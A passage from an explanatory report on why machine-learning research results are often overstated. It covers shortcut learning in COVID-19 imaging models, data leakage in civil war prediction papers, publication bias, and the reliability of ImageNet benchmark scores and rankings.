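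A few teams avoided the worst design by taking infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* used 250 of each from two hospitals in Lombardy. Its model had an AUROC of 0.89 in internal testing and 0.81 on 110 further patients from one of the hospitals. On those 110 patients, the model's sensitivity was 80%, compared with about 63% for two radiologists who had no clinical information. The AUROCs are far below 0.99 but probably closer to what an X-ray can reveal. The Wuhan team also drew both groups from one hospital, and its CT model was 96% accurate at a second hospital. So good results were not always due to shortcuts, although a test at one other hospital is limited evidence.

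Scarce data explains why researchers used poor datasets, but not why they drew strong conclusions from them. Of the 37 deep learning papers, 22 did not adequately report their limitations or possible biases. Researchers could have disclosed in one sentence that the controls were toddlers. They could also have easily checked the model by covering the lungs in the images and running it again.

Hospitals seem to have been more cautious than researchers. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. COVID-Net did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. The overconfidence was therefore mainly in the research literature, and it probably did harm mainly by wasting effort during a pandemic.

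### Larger datasets had the same problem

Researchers might have hoped that the problem would disappear as more images became available. Pedrosa and colleagues trained the same type of model separately on four datasets, the largest of which merged public collections into 284,793 X-rays. It contained 5,751 positive images, 14 times as many as GitHub-COVID. AUROCs were above 0.98 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and between 0.55 and 0.84 when they came from different ones. (The paper's abstract attaches these two ranges to the wrong tests, as its own wording makes clear.)

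Adding images does not weaken a shortcut if the positive and negative images still come from different sources. Most of the added positive images came from one Spanish hospital group, and the negative ones still came mainly from American collections made before the pandemic. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B could each send a million X-rays and the marker would still predict every label.

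Better labels helped somewhat. Pedrosa and colleagues had two radiologists annotate a subset of the X-rays, with all writing on the images blacked out, and continued training the model on these annotations. The AUROC range across datasets rose to 0.61–0.88, and the model focused more on the signs that radiologists look for. But the AUROC stayed below 0.6 on X-rays from a Portuguese emergency department, where doctors would most want a quick answer. Many infected patients there presumably had nothing visible on their X-rays, so no dataset could have enabled the model to detect them.

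### External tests in more recent work

Recent studies of other diseases show smaller drops in performance. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested a diagnostic model for CT or MRI scans on both internal and external data. They report lower performance on the external data in all six, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03.

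| Task | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or normal (chest CT) | AUROC 0.91, sensitivity 87.9%, specificity 87.2% | AUROC 0.90, sensitivity 83.4%, specificity 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer (MRI) | AUROC 0.95, sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | AUROC 0.91, sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Cancer spread to bone (CT) | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis (brain MRI) | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.933 |
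| Nasopharynx (MRI) | AUROC 0.92, sensitivity 79.5%, specificity 91% | AUROC 0.88, sensitivity 74.3%, specificity 92.8% |
| Neck fractures (CT) | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

At least one performance measure fell in every study, but in three studies another measure rose. The COVID-19 model became less sensitive and more specific at the new site, which may mean only that its alarm threshold suited the two sites differently. The fracture model had the most serious decline. Among 1,000 patients without a fracture, it would raise 60 false alarms at its internal false-alarm rate and 300 at its external rate. The external patients in that study were older.

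Six studies are too few to establish how much performance typically falls on outside data, and they are not a random sample. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 records and discarded 211 at the first stage because they reported no external validation. The remaining teams had chosen to test for a loss and may have built more robust models. The review also contains slips, such as listing the nasopharynx study's task as detecting prostate cancer. A larger review that Suleman and colleagues cite covered 86 deep learning algorithms in radiology. Performance fell on outside data for 81% of them, and for nearly a quarter the AUROC fell by 0.10 or more. The 0.23 fall that DeGrave and colleagues found is therefore unusually large, though smaller falls are common.

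Some of these losses can be reduced. In the multiple sclerosis study, adding artificially generated lesions to the training images raised the external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933. Demographic shortcuts remain a concern. Suleman and colleagues cite research showing that models can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and that models that rely less on demographic information tend to perform better in new hospitals.

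External tests are still rare in some fields. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviews 264 studies of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease from nine types of data, including brain scans, voice recordings and handwriting. Median accuracy was 95.3% among the 252 studies that reported it, but only 20 of the 264 (7.6%) included an external test. In eight of the ten studies that allowed a comparison, models performed worse on external tests than on internal ones. The sample favours frequently cited papers, so the shares may differ in the rest of the literature. Most of the labels were doctors' diagnoses, and the review puts the accuracy of even specialists' diagnoses at about 80–84%. A model that agrees with such labels 95% of the time could therefore be considerably less accurate at detecting the disease itself.

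## Civil war prediction and the effect of leakage

Political scientists traditionally studied civil war with logistic regression, mainly to explain past wars. The method adds up weighted features of a country, such as its income and population, and converts the sum into a probability of war. In the 2010s some political scientists began to judge models by how well they predicted cases held back from training, and turned to more complex methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Several papers then reported that these methods predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, with near-perfect scores.

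Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, started with 124 papers from 2016 to May 2021 and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four papers, and every error was a form of leakage. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed that complex models outperformed logistic regression, and all four had appeared in leading political science journals.

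The other eight papers may still contain errors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) explain in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an early draft of the work, that they looked for errors in the text and code of all 12 papers but, with one exception, re-ran only those in which they had found a problem.

### Four papers and their corrected scores

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) tested a random forest on 896 cases from after 2000, of which 19 were outbreaks of civil war. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 features had no values at all. The researchers filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the ones that are present. But they imputed the training and test data together and included the outcome in the imputation. The method could therefore fill in each test case with values typical of earlier cases with the same outcome,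 war or peace, and the random forest could recover the outcome from those values.

The error also favoured the complex model over the simple one. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a preprint that details each correction, Kapoor and Narayanan examine one important feature, agricultural exports as a share of the economy. In the original data, cases of war and peace overlapped widely on this feature. Among the imputed values, the two groups did not overlap at all, and the peaceful cases fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that a value between two limits means peace, but logistic regression can only raise or lower the probability steadily as a feature increases.

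Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with simulated data. They generated 2,000 cases, half of them wars, with one feature that was on average one standard deviation higher for wars. The best possible rule classifies 69% of such cases correctly. They then deleted between 0% and 95% of the feature's values and imputed them as Muchlinski and colleagues had done. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though losing information should make prediction harder.

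Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) inherited this mistake. They reused the training dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed, in which about 17% of the values had originally been missing, and split it into training and test data. Wang wrote his paper to criticise the methods of Muchlinski and colleagues, so his strong results for complex models could easily look like independent confirmation.

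Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different error. They wanted to show the benefits of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple models, and civil war was only one of their examples. They used every variable except the outcome in an existing dataset as a feature. Some of those variables were other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress, and others, such as the aim of the rebels, had a value only if a war had begun.

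The table compares each paper's leading complex model with its best logistic regression model. Scores are AUROCs, except those from Kaufman and colleagues, who reported accuracy.

| Paper | Error | Complex model: reported → corrected | Logistic regression: reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Training and test data imputed together | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Reuse of an imputed dataset | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
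| Wang | Reuse of an imputed dataset | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Features that stand in for the outcome | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

After correction, no complex model had a substantial advantage. Wang's lead of 0.14 shrank to 0.01, and disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on data from before 1988 and tested them on later data.

The corrections for Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang are the most informative, because Kapoor and Narayanan kept the same imputation method and applied it to the training and test data separately. They had to use another method for Muchlinski and colleagues, since the original one cannot fill in a feature that has no values. That change may explain some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.64. Kapoor and Narayanan also do not endorse testing on data with 95% of the values missing. With only 19 wars, an AUROC of 0.64 has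 a standard error of about 0.07 by a common formula, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 could easily be chance. The re-analysis therefore removes the evidence that complex models predict civil war better, but it does not prove that they never could.

### Three families and eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three families, which contain eight types.

| Family | Type | Example |
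|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Scoring a model on the data it learned from |
| | Joint preprocessing | Imputing training and test data together |
| | Joint feature selection | Using all patients to choose the genes most closely related to a disease |
| | Duplicates | Copies of one chest X-ray in both sets, as in some COVID-19 datasets |
| Features the model should not have | Illegitimate features | Using blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
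| Test data that do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Training on data from 1995 to predict events in 1985 |
| | Non-independence | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving the borderline cases out of a test for autism |

The third family is unusually broad because it includes sampling bias, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge earlier work did not count as leakage. They include it because it also produces scores higher than the claim justifies. Testing a model at one hospital and making claims about all hospitals therefore counts as leakage in their scheme.

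Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so software can't determine this unless someone specifies the purpose. For example, a hospital can't use prescriptions for high blood pressure to find undiagnosed cases, but it can use them to estimate next year's drug costs.

Joint feature selection is an easy mistake to miss because researchers can make it and still appear to test their model properly. They often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. A well-known example in the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman shows how a model trained on pure noise can pass such a test. The version here uses invented numbers.

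A researcher has 50 patients, 25 of them ill, and 5,000 yes-or-no features, each set by a coin flip. A typical feature matches the diagnosis in 25 of the 50 patients, but about 80 of the 5,000 will match in 33 or more by chance. Using all 50 patients, the researcher picks the 100 features that match best, which agree with the diagnosis 67% of the time on average. She predicts illness whenever most of the 100 are "yes", and then runs cross-validation. For any one patient, about 67 of the 100 features are right, give or take five, so the majority is almost always right and the score is close to 100%. For new patients, the features are still coin flips, so the rule is right half the time.

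Cross-validation fails here because the researcher has already used the held-out patients to choose the features. She can avoid this by choosing the features again in each round, using only the 40 patients in the training parts. Her features will then match the other ten patients about half of the time, so cross-validation will give a score of about 50%.

### How many papers leakage has affected

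Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. They list these reviews on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. When they last updated the list, in May 2024, it contained 41 papers from 30 fields, ranging from genomics and satellite imaging to computer security. Together, the reviews had identified 648 papers affected by leakage.

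One review of attempts to predict court decisions accounts for 156 of the 648 papers, or 24%. Totals have also changed with the method of counting. The 2021 draft counted any kind of pitfall and listed all 62 COVID-19 imaging papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, while the current table lists 16 of them.

For 20 of the 41 entries, the table also gives the number of papers examined. Across these entries, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected, and the share in a single review ranged from 15% to 100%. The 55% is not an estimate of how common leakage is in science, because researchers are more likely to review a field in which they already suspect a problem, and reviews that found no leakage are not on the list. Most reviewers also read only the papers and not the code, which biases the share downward. Kapoor and Narayanan present their total as a lower bound on the number of affected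 papers, which is fair because the list includes only known failures.

A random sample gives a better idea of what is typical in one field. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers drawn at random from an estimated 1,585 that tried to predict which parts of a program contain faults. It checked each paper for nine design and reporting problems and found 427 instances in total, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. Most of these problems were not necessarily leakage, and a reporting problem need not make a result wrong. But almost half of the papers gave too little information for others to reproduce the work easily, so leakage in them would be hard to find.

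### How much each type inflates a score

Two preprints from 2026 measured how much leakage changes results, rather than how many papers it affects. Both ran the same analysis twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047 datasets, each a table of cases labelled with one of two classes. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, two of them synthetic. The table gives the average increase in AUROC. Some of Roth's figures come from a subset of the datasets.

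| Leak | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Putting features on a common scale using all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with a feature's median over all the data | Not reported | −0.001 |
| Choosing features using all the data | 0.001 with few features, 0.018 with many | 0.019 with noise features added |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome over all the data | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Copying test cases into the training data | 0.013 to 0.026, with 10% duplication | 0.015, with 20% of test cases copied |
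| Choosing among ten models by test score | 0.040 | Not tested |
| Ignoring the order of events in time | 0.023 | Not tested |

The two studies agree that scaling the data before splitting them, a mistake textbooks often warn about, hardly matters on ordinary tabular data. Leaks that involve the outcome or repeat test cases in the training data matter more, and their effect depends on the model. In Sharma's experiments, duplicates raised the AUROC of random forests by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by 0.007, because a flexible model can memorise individual cases. Joint feature selection raised the AUROC of logistic regression more than that of random forests.

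Small datasets make most leaks worse. When one class is rare, as outbreaks of war are, researchers often copy its cases until the classes are balanced. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of the same case can end up in both. Roth found that this leak raised the AUROC by 0.247 with 50 cases and by 0.069 with 2,000.

Joint imputation made far more difference in the civil war papers than the −0.001 that Sharma measured, probably because their imputation used the outcome. Sharma deleted 20% of the values and filled the gaps with medians, without using the outcome. Muchlinski and colleagues used the outcome, and over 95% of their test values were missing. Colaresi and Mahmood's data had only about as many gaps as Sharma's, but their random forest still lost 0.16 after correction. Both errors count as "joint preprocessing" in Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme,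 so the type of a leak is a poor guide to its size. It is more useful to ask how much the held-out answers could influence the model or the test data.

The figure of 0.040 for choosing among ten models combines the winner's curse with a real difference between models, because Roth compared the winner with a model picked at random. On datasets cut to 100,000 cases, where chance has little effect, the winner still led by 0.035. Roth estimates that chance accounts for about 90% of the increase at typical dataset sizes. This assumes that the gain from rerunning one model with different random starting values and reporting the best run is due to chance alone. Roth gives two figures for this gain with ten runs, 0.045 and 0.016, and the lower one would put the share due to chance well under half.

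The two studies should be treated as provisional for other reasons too. Roth is the sole author of the preprint, discloses that language models were the principal tools for writing and analysis, and has not yet released the raw results. Sharma's eight datasets include several on which models score almost perfectly without any leak, so a leak could raise those scores only slightly. Neither study covers images or text. The average effect of ignoring time comes from only 14 datasets, and the effect varied widely among them. The broad ranking is more credible than the individual figures, because the two studies used different data and their results agree where they overlap.

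### Weak baselines, chance and unpublished results

Even a score free of leakage can support an exaggerated claim if the baseline is too weak. Kaufman and colleagues compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time because 918 of their 6,610 cases were wars. With the leaking features, AdaBoost scored 99.0%, 13 points higher. But civil wars often last for years, so a rule that predicts the same outcome as last year is right 97.5% of the time. Without the leaking features, AdaBoost scored 97.4%, so it was no more accurate than that rule.

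The rule has no value as a warning because it never predicts a new war, which is what a government would most want to know about. In their abstract, Kaufman and colleagues mention predicting outbreaks of war, but the outcome they used was whether a war was going on.

One of the other models in the comparison had a faulty setting that made it predict peace every time. It scored 86.2% in the paper and 97.5% after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the setting and removed the leaking features. Researchers have more reason to look for faults in their own method than in the methods they compare it with, so errors of this kind will tend to make the new method look better than it is. The logistic regression models in the civil war papers were not an especially demanding baseline either, since political scientists had designed them to explain wars, not to predict them.

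One model can also appear better than another by chance. Nine of the 12 civil war papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Blair and Sambanis (2020) tested their model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUROC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score and found no significant difference between this model and its four rivals.

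Reporting an interval does not always solve this. A common way to calculate one from five-fold cross-validation treats the five scores as independent, although the models share most of their training data. In Roth's experiments, intervals calculated this way contained the score on a large held-out set 55% of the time, rather than the intended 95%.

Readers also see only the results that researchers choose to publish. Suppose many teams each build a test for a brain disorder and try it on 40 patients, and every test has a true accuracy of 75%. By chance, 30% of the teams will score at least 80%. If only those teams publish, the average published accuracy will be 83%. Results from larger studies vary less, and journals may accept those studies whatever the result, so their published average will be closer to 75%. In the literature, models will then appear to get worse as the number of patients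 grows.

Published studies of brain disorders do show this pattern. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, note that reported accuracy in several such fields falls as samples grow, although more data should maintain or improve a properly trained model's accuracy. They attribute the fall to publication bias and to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a particular dataset. They model the reported scores by assuming that accuracy rises towards a limit as samples grow, that overfitting adds an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and that teams publish only scores above some threshold. They then estimate the limit from the published scores. In simulations where they knew the true curve, the method came close to it.

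They compared three of their estimates with later, larger studies that they had not used.

| Condition, diagnosed from brain images | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91%, sample of 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80%, sample of 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75%, sample of 1,026 |

The later result falls within the interval for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia but well below it for autism, where the corrected estimate was still too optimistic. Saidi and colleagues inferred publication bias from the pattern of published scores and did not count unpublished studies. Larger studies may also recruit more varied patients who are harder to classify, which could explain part of the pattern.

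Publication bias and leakage can reinforce each other, because leakage usually makes a result more impressive and impressive results are easier to publish. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research that found that papers that fail to replicate are cited more than papers that replicate. These effects may help explain why all the errors they found in civil war research were in the papers with the most striking claims.

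### Why readers miss leakage, and whether checklists help

Kapoor and Narayanan discovered the four errors by reading the code, and they say that none could be inferred from the text of the papers. Muchlinski and colleagues did not report that over 95% of their test values were missing. Two groups of critics examined their methods, and Muchlinski and colleagues published revised code in response. The imputation error was in both the original and the revised code, but neither group had mentioned it. Peer reviewers have less chance of finding such errors, because journals often do not require researchers to submit code or data for review. Even when journals do, checking the code takes a long time.

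Political scientists who want to explain past wars normally impute the whole dataset at once, which is accepted practice, so the researchers may not have thought they were doing anything unusual. It becomes an error when part of the data is used to represent an unknown future. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that success in tasks such as image recognition may also have led researchers to expect too much of models that predict social events. They don't see leakage as a sign of carelessness, and Narayanan reports several such failures in his own applied work.

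Textbooks and online forums warn against imputing training and test data together. A team with so many missing values could still have obtained better evidence by hiding the outcomes of the test cases during imputation and scoring the model again. This would have been harder for Colaresi, Mahmood and Wang because Muchlinski and colleagues had not shared the code they used to impute the training dataset. In 777 rows of that dataset, the original does not record whether a war began but the imputed version records peace, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not establish how those values got there.

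As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers fill in and publish with their paper. The answers have to justify three claims: that the test data played no part in building the model, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the cases the paper makes claims about. Reviewers could then challenge a specific statement without going through all the code.

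Kapoor and Narayanan applied the sheets to the four civil war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error. This is weak evidence, because they designed the sheets and already knew what the errors were. A stronger test would be to give the sheets to researchers who don't know whether their work contains a leak, and compare how many leaks they find with how many a similar group finds without the sheets.

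The sheets seem most likely to help when researchers know what they did but not that it was wrong. Muchlinski and colleagues could have written that they imputed all the data together, and a reader with the right training would have noticed the error. The sheets help less when researchers do not know how someone else prepared the data they use. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a wrong answer could give false reassurance, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that the sheets may fail in fields where neither researchers nor reviewers know much about machine learning.

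Software makes some leaks easier to prevent. Common programming tools can repeat every preparation step within each round of cross-validation, using only the training part, which would stop the researcher with 5,000 coin flips from fooling herself. These tools cannot detect a feature that stands in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend that fields follow modelling competitions by having an independent group keep the test data secret and do the scoring. This prevents researchers from using the test answers, but the organisers still have to choose suitable features and test cases.

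## ImageNet models tested on newly collected images

For about a decade, researchers compared image recognition models on the same published images and had access to the test answers, which no independent group kept secret. The best-known collection was ImageNet, which *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) describes as more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, such as "sea snake", "sandwich" and "leopard". The labels came largely from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After training on these images, a model labels 50,000 others, and its accuracy is the share of those images for which its top prediction matches the recorded label.

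CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet and consists of tiny images in ten categories, 10,000 of them in the test set. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that more than 15,000 papers give results on it. He writes that researchers put test sets on the internet even though statistical theory called for them to be kept secret.

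### Why reuse should inflate scores

The winner's curse is small with 50,000 test images. The best of 1,000 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would score only about 0.6 percentage points too high. But researchers also use each score to decide what to try next, which can inflate scores far more.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a researcher submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 51.6%. She then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer across all 1,000 sets for each question. The sets now match the answer key about 50.4% of the time on average, and the majority answers score about 60%, though they would score about 50% on new questions.

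Researchers kept the changes that raised a model's ImageNet score and built on them. This can fit models to the test set, a problem called adaptive overfitting. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) called the best accuracy figures questionable because researchers had used the same test sets for years to select the models.

### Rebuilding the test sets

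To test image classifiers on new images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students on the team did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Crowdworkers looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the team called the share who picked it the image's selection frequency. They then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

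Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank: original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 → 30 |
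| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Chance explains at most about one point of such a drop. On a more lenient measure, which gives a model five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues equate that drop with about five years of progress. Claims that models had surpassed human accuracy also look weaker, because those claims depend on the absolute score.

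### Why overfitting is an unlikely explanation

The drop for a single model could come from adaptive overfitting or from a difference between the old and new images. Comparing a series of models can help distinguish the two causes. If researchers had made their later gains by fitting the old test images, those gains should shrink on new ones. Instead, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the original ImageNet test to 28.2 on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the best model's lead over cuda-convnet grew from 9.9 points to 18.0.

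Recht and colleagues conclude that better models are also more robust, but the CIFAR-10 results may be due more to the 100% ceiling on accuracy. They sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. In the simplest version, all images in a test are equally difficult and accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. At difficulty 0, classifiers with skills of 1.2 and 2.1 score 88% and 98%. At difficulty 0.45, they score 77% and 95%, almost exactly what cuda-convnet and the best model scored on the new images. A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to make the better model lose less accuracy, without overfitting or extra robustness.

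The researchers also showed how much image difficulty matters. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using images that more workers had picked.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
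| Picked by the most workers | 93% | +2.1 points |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Accuracy still differed by about 14 points depending on which set was used, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, neither the models' ranking nor their gains would reveal it. They suggest two reasons why reuse may have done so little harm. Researchers may respond mainly to scores that beat the record, which limits how much they learn about the test set, and the models they try may be too similar to exploit its quirks.

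### A bias in choosing the new images

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that matching the selection frequencies did not make the new ImageNet images about as easy as the old ones, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is.

In an invented example of the effect, nine in ten people would pick a clear photograph and six in ten would pick an unclear one. ImageNet contains only clear photographs because its creators filtered out the others. A new pool from Flickr contains 1,000 clear photographs and 4,000 unclear ones. The researchers take an ImageNet image that nine of ten workers picked and look for new images that were picked equally often.

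| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the pool | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance that exactly nine of ten workers pick one | 38.7% | 4.0% |
| Expected number with nine votes | 387 | 161 |

Of the 548 candidates, 29% are unclear photographs that were selected by chance. Ten new workers would select the ImageNet images 90% of the time and the candidates meant to match them 81% of the time. If a model labels 80% of clear photographs and 50% of unclear ones correctly, it scores 80% on the ImageNet images and 71% on the candidates. Its accuracy appears to fall by nine points, although it labels each kind of photograph as accurately as before.

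Asking more workers about each image reduces the bias. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the share of the new test set that behaves like unfiltered Flickr images is (α + β) / (n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. With α = β = 2, the share is 29% for 10 workers and 9% for 40.

The team then had 40 workers judge each image, with old and new images mixed together. Workers picked the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the old and 73% for the new. Reweighting the new images using these better measurements cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two corrections for the remaining noise brought it down to 4.6 and 3.6 points (the latter with a margin of 1.5). After correction, a one-point gain on the old test set corresponded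 to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, instead of 1.13.

The exact figure depends on the assumed distribution of selection frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues also paid workers more and screened them, which probably explains why both percentages rose. But the bias also appears in the original data. When the team repeated the matching with five of the workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

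The models are less accurate on less recognisable photographs, so the drop is real. But reading the 11.7 points as a loss on equally difficult images overestimates that loss about threefold, so even a check on an overconfident claim can lead to too strong a conclusion.

The original images may also have been unusually easy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching captions on the web without looking at the images. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new dataset. Shirali and Hardt argue that ImageNet's creators favoured stereotypical examples of each category by having people look at the images and judge them.

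### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Test labels can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used models to flag suspicious labels in ten common datasets and asked five crowdworkers about each flagged example. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

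| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Text | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

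The average was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because people looked only at labels that a model had flagged. For ImageNet, experts also reviewed 1,000 images that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which puts the total for ImageNet near 20%. About three-quarters of the estimated errors are in unflagged images, a rare measure of how much a model misses when it checks labels, as the lidar engineers' model did. By the experts' counts, about half of the estimated errors are photographs that show two of the categories, so the recorded label is right but incomplete.

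Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues compared the models only on mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a better label. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

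Images that were originally mislabelled make up only 2.9% of the cleaned test set, too few to change the models' overall ranking. The researchers raised that share by removing correctly labelled images, and ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once it reached about 9%. To see why the ranking changes, suppose a large model leads by 2 points on correctly labelled images and trails by 20 on mislabelled ones, when both models are scored against corrected labels. At 2.9%, the large model's overall lead is 0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 20, or about 1.3 points. At 9%, it is 0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 20, which is almost zero.

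Practitioners can therefore mostly trust the ranking when choosing a model for a carefully labelled dataset, but with messier company data they may pick the wrong model and never see the mistake in the score. The size of the reversal is less certain, because a ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images and proposed the alternative labels, which may have favoured models that resemble it.

### The case for trusting rankings

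Hardt accepts most of these criticisms of benchmark scores but still defends benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their scientific value lies mainly in ranking models, not in the scores. A researcher choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, not whether the better one is 83% or 72% accurate. Even a benchmark with noisy labels and unusually easy images is useful for this if the design that does better on it also does better on other datasets.

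*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) is the most demanding test of this. In earlier comparisons, the models were still trained on ImageNet, and the new images usually shared its categories, sources or labelling methods. Salaudeen and Hardt instead built a dataset of the same size that was as different from ImageNet as possible. They chose 1,000 unrelated categories that ImageNet lacks and selected web images by their captions, with no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on this dataset, allowing each the same amount of tuning.

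Accuracy on the new images ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Each also improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had on ImageNet. The chance of nine designs ranking in the same order by luck is 1 in 362,880. This is strong evidence that a decade of work on ImageNet produced better methods for recognising images in general, and that people who dismissed that progress as overfitting were too pessimistic.

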